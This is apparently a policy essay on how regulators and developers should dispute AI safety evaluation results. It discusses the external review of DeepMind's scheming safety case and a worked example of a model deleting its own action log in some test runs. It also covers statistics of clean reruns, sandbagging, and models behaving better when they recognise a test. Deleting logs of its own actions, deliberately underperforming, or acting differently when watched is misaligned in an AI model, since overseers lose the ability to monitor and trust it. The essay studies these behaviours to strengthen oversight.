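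A threshold answers the objection only if someone can measure whether a model is below it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules, warned that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not exist yet. Until those methods exist, a duty to show that such a risk is below a threshold could still act as a ban.

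### How outsiders challenged DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model could do that only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

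Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, far longer than the 21 days a developer may get to answer the European Commission. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

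The reviewers looked for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. One step assumed that ordinary oversight prevents people from doing severe harm unless they are extremely stealthy. The reviewers answered with two accidents that did severe harm without anyone having to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

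CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one because it lost less than $1 billion, the threshold for severe harm that the reviewers chose themselves after finding no definition in DeepMind's paper. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but not how often someone could do this on purpose.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini had not shown top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked this ability in real use. They also wrote three "counter-cases", arguing in each that the safety case relied on something unjustified. In one, they argued that DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

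This is a workable way to divide the burden. The challenger must identify a weak step and explain why it is weak, and the developer must then answer. It is harder to decide how many doubts may remain at the end. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a defeater is unmitigated, but a determined reviewer can nearly always think of more defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist for finding them. One item is to check whether a test that supposedly shows a model lacks an ability was designed by people who had assumed that AI lacks it.

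Grading objections by severity would help divide the burden. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table that lists each objection's status and severity. It rates the possibility that an AI acts faster than its overseers can respond as high and unresolved, and noisy results from human comparison groups as moderate. A regulator could require the developer to answer the first objection but allow the model's release while the second remains unresolved.

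The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment, but they judged it by the standards for such a decision. This is harsh if DeepMind meant the safety case only as research.

### Three missing logs and a clean rerun

Many disputes will be about something much smaller, such as a few odd results. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model working on a simulated company network will delete the log of its own actions. The log disappears in 3 of 100 runs. The developer says the log was deleted by a clean-up program that the evaluator had left running. The developer removes the program, repeats the test and reports no deletions in 100 runs.

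If the model deletes the log 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no deletions in 100 reruns is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. A clean rerun is therefore decent evidence against a rate of 3%. But three deletions in 100 runs are also consistent with a true rate of 1%, and at that rate the chance of seeing no deletions in 100 runs is more than a third.

| True rate of deletion | Chance of 100 clean runs | Chance of 299 clean runs |
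|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 36.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 74.1% |

The developer needs 299 clean runs to exclude a log-deletion rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and nearly 3,000 to exclude 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a model that does 100,000 tasks a day would delete about 100 logs a day.

The developer also claims that removing the program made the difference. If it made no difference, three deletions among the 200 runs would all fall in the first 100 about 12% of the time. The rerun therefore favours the developer's explanation by about eight to one over the possibility that the removal had no effect, which is useful but far from conclusive evidence.

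Two tests could help more than arguing over the rerun. The evaluator could run its original set-up with no model in it, just as a water laboratory tests a blank of clean water. If the log still disappears now and then, the program is causing the loss. Someone should also run a script that deletes the log in the developer's new set-up, to check whether the rerun would have detected a real deletion.

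### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the evidence in a clean result. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The likelihood ratio after n clean runs is

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is an unacceptable rate of bad behaviour and p_s is an acceptable one. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and smaller ratios favour the developer.

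If an acceptable model fails 0.1% of runs and an unacceptable one fails 3%, the developer's 100 clean runs are 19 times as likely to come from the acceptable model as from the unacceptable one. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the same result is 1.7 times as likely from the acceptable model, and it would take 458 clean runs to reach a factor of ten. Each side will prefer the pair of rates that helps it, so the regulator should choose the rates before the test.

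Kaur works for APIsec, a security-testing company that may benefit commercially from the paper's conclusion that a skilled attacker can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and anyone can check it.

The more important weakness is the formula's assumption that runs are roughly independent. Suppose the developer repeated ten scenarios ten times each. Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than runs of 100 different scenarios would. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 100 runs are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would then complete the test without a failure about 59% of the time,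 rather than 37%. Kaur treats this use of the correction as an approximation.

The evaluator, too, may have found one strange situation instead of a general habit if all three deletions happened in one scenario. Published figures often leave this unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader cannot work out what share of the responses were harmful.

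### When the model recognises the test

Extra runs do not help much if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) found that models tended to behave more safely when they recognised an evaluation, and that the effect was generally stronger in larger models.

Suppose the model deletes its log in 3% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the developer's reruns as tests. Its deletion rate in the reruns is then only 0.6%, which raises the chance of 100 clean runs from 4.8% to 55%. If it recognises every rerun, all of them will be clean, and even a million would provide no evidence of how it behaves in real tasks.

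A model may recognise a rerun as a test more easily than the original. By then the developer knows what the evaluator was looking for and may have trained the model on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to cheat. A network without stray programs may also look less like a real company's. The rerun should therefore use a frozen copy of the original model, and someone other than the developer should run it if possible.

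Test recognition casts less doubt on the three deletions, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would have made fewer deletions. But recognising a test might also make a model behave worse, as AISI acknowledged about GPT-6 Astra.

### The same dispute under four rules

The outcome also depends on what records survive. In the first column of the table, records show that the clean-up program was running during the three failed runs, but they don't show what deleted the log. In the second, nobody can show that the program was running. The table assumes that the judge trusts the developer's rerun.

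| Rule | Records show the program was running | No records |
|---|---|---|
| Reports are conclusive | Failure stands | Failure stands |
| *Salisbury* | Developer probably wins | Too close to call |
| Drug testing | Rerun replaces the result, but is too short for a 1% limit | Developer should not release the model |
| Anti-doping | Evaluator must show that the program was not to blame | Failure stands |

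The Ninth Circuit's rule in *Union Oil* covers a company's own certified reports, so it would apply only if the developer had run the first test itself. It would also work less well for AI than for wastewater, because a permit specifies what a plant must sample and when, whereas a developer that chooses its own tests could respond to the rule by choosing easier ones.

Under the rule from *Salisbury*, the developer must produce specific evidence of an error, but the evaluator must still persuade the judge that the failure was real. If the clean-up program was running and the judge thinks it as likely as the model to have caused the failure, the rerun's eight-to-one support is enough for the developer to win. Without records, the program's role is only conjecture. A judge who gave that explanation a 10% chance before the rerun would give it about 47% afterwards, and the evaluator would narrowly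 win. A judge who started at 12% would find for the developer.

Under the drug-testing rule, the developer must justify releasing the model. The stray program would probably count as an assignable cause, so the rerun could replace the failed test if the developer had fixed the number of runs in advance. But 100 clean runs do not rule out a deletion rate of 1%, so a developer with a 1% limit still needs a longer test. Without an assignable cause, all 200 runs count, and three deletions in 200 runs is a rate of 1.5%, which is over the limit.

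Under the staged anti-doping rule, the developer would first have to prove that the evaluator departed from its own standard. If the standard forbids background programs, the developer can prove a departure and easily argue that the program could have deleted the logs. The evaluator then has to show that the program didn't delete them. A thousand runs without a model in which no logs went missing would be strong evidence. But if the standard doesn't mention background programs, there is no departure and the failure stands, even if the program deleted all three logs. This would give evaluators a reason to write vague standards.

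### Who holds the evidence

Under any rule that lets the developer contest the result, a full transcript of each failed run could settle the dispute in minutes, because it would list the commands the model gave. The evaluator usually has the transcripts if it ran the test on its own computers. The developer's servers may have a copy of the model's inputs and outputs, but the European Commission can order a developer to switch such logging off. Whoever holds the transcripts should have to keep and produce them, and should lose the benefit of the doubt if it threw them away after the dispute began.

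The developer normally holds the weights, so the evaluator may be unable to tell whether a rerun used the same model. It is reasonable to require the developer to keep a copy of the tested version and let the evaluator run it. If the developer has already changed the model, a passing rerun may show that the developer fixed the problem, but not that the tested version was free of it.

Secret test items are harder to share, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. WADA had a similar reason for withholding its test kits from Veerpalu's experts. The evaluator could hand over the three failed runs and stop using the test items they contain. But the developer might also want the 97 runs that passed, to see whether the clean-up program had been active in those too. An independent expert could check that without showing the developer the items.

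*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors receive confidential information in proportion to the level of assurance they want to give. It also proposes that companies have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. At the highest of its four assurance levels, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. But the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now an evaluator has to trust some of what a developer says about its rerun.

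### Telling the developer what the test requires

A regulator can lose in court even if it measured correctly, if it never told the company how it would measure. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, wanted Chrysler to recall about 91,000 cars because their rear seat-belt anchorages had failed a strength test. The two sides agreed on what had happened in the test.

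The test pulls on the belt through a metal block shaped like a human pelvis. The force must rise to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and the anchorage must hold for ten more. The safety standard did not specify where to put the block. Chrysler had put it against the seat back and certified the cars. NHTSA's contractor put it further forward, and an anchorage gave way at 2,829 pounds. When Chrysler repeated the test with the block in that position, its anchorages failed too.

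The court reversed the recall order because NHTSA had not given Chrysler fair notice of where the block should go. NHTSA relied on a general statement from 1991 that cars must pass in every condition a standard leaves open. The court found that statement too vague, partly because NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back and NHTSA had tested other cars that way.

The same reasoning could decide an AI case. If a regulator bans models that delete their own logs in more than 1% of runs, developers need to know what counts as a deletion, which tools the model will have, how many runs the evaluator will do, and how it will treat a run that crashes. The evaluator can publish all this and still keep the individual tasks secret. Publishing the method before testing also stops the evaluator from choosing the conditions or the scoring rule after seeing the results.

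American developers had much less notice than that in June 2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, said that "nobody knows what the requirements are" for government approval of a powerful model. It predicted that officials would refuse every release until they had a standard, which proved too pessimistic when the government approved Fable 5 at the end of that month. Even so, developers could not have known beforehand what would satisfy the government.

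NHTSA never claimed that the Chrysler cars were unsafe, and the court's fair notice ruling covered only a recall for breaking the standard. A regulator with a separate power to stop dangerous models might be able to use it without having described the exact test, but it would have to prove the danger. The law was less settled than the opinion suggests. Ringgenberg (1999) found two conflicting lines of cases in the same court, one of which let agencies apply new interpretations of their rules to past conduct.

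Passing an official test before release does not protect a company forever. The EPA certified a group of Chrysler's 1975 cars, then found that many exceeded emission limits on the road. The D.C. Circuit upheld the recall even though much of the problem came from how hard the cars were to maintain, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980). A developer whose model passes its tests but then deletes logs in customers' offices could be in the same position, and blaming the customers' set-up might not help.

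### Whether the model stays on sale meanwhile

Chrysler won its seat-belt appeal, but the court had refused to suspend the recall in the meantime, so the company had already started notifying owners and offering repairs. Anthropic likewise had to keep Fable 5 offline while it argued about the jailbreak. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model would stay available until a judge ordered otherwise, and the public would bear the risk until then.

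Neither extreme seems necessary for the missing logs, because the developer could take away the model's permission to delete files and leave the rest of the product running. A few hundred more runs should take days or weeks, whereas a lawsuit can take years.

The number of clean runs needed to lift the restriction depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur's rule is the formula for upholding a doubtful failure, written in terms of odds. Suppose the model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1%, which is unsafe, or 0.5%, which is safe. The developer needs 276 clean runs if releasing an unsafe model is four times as bad as delaying a safe one, and 915 if it is 100 times as bad.

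The law should also set a deadline for the evaluator to check those runs, because the evaluator has little reason to hurry once its restriction is in place.
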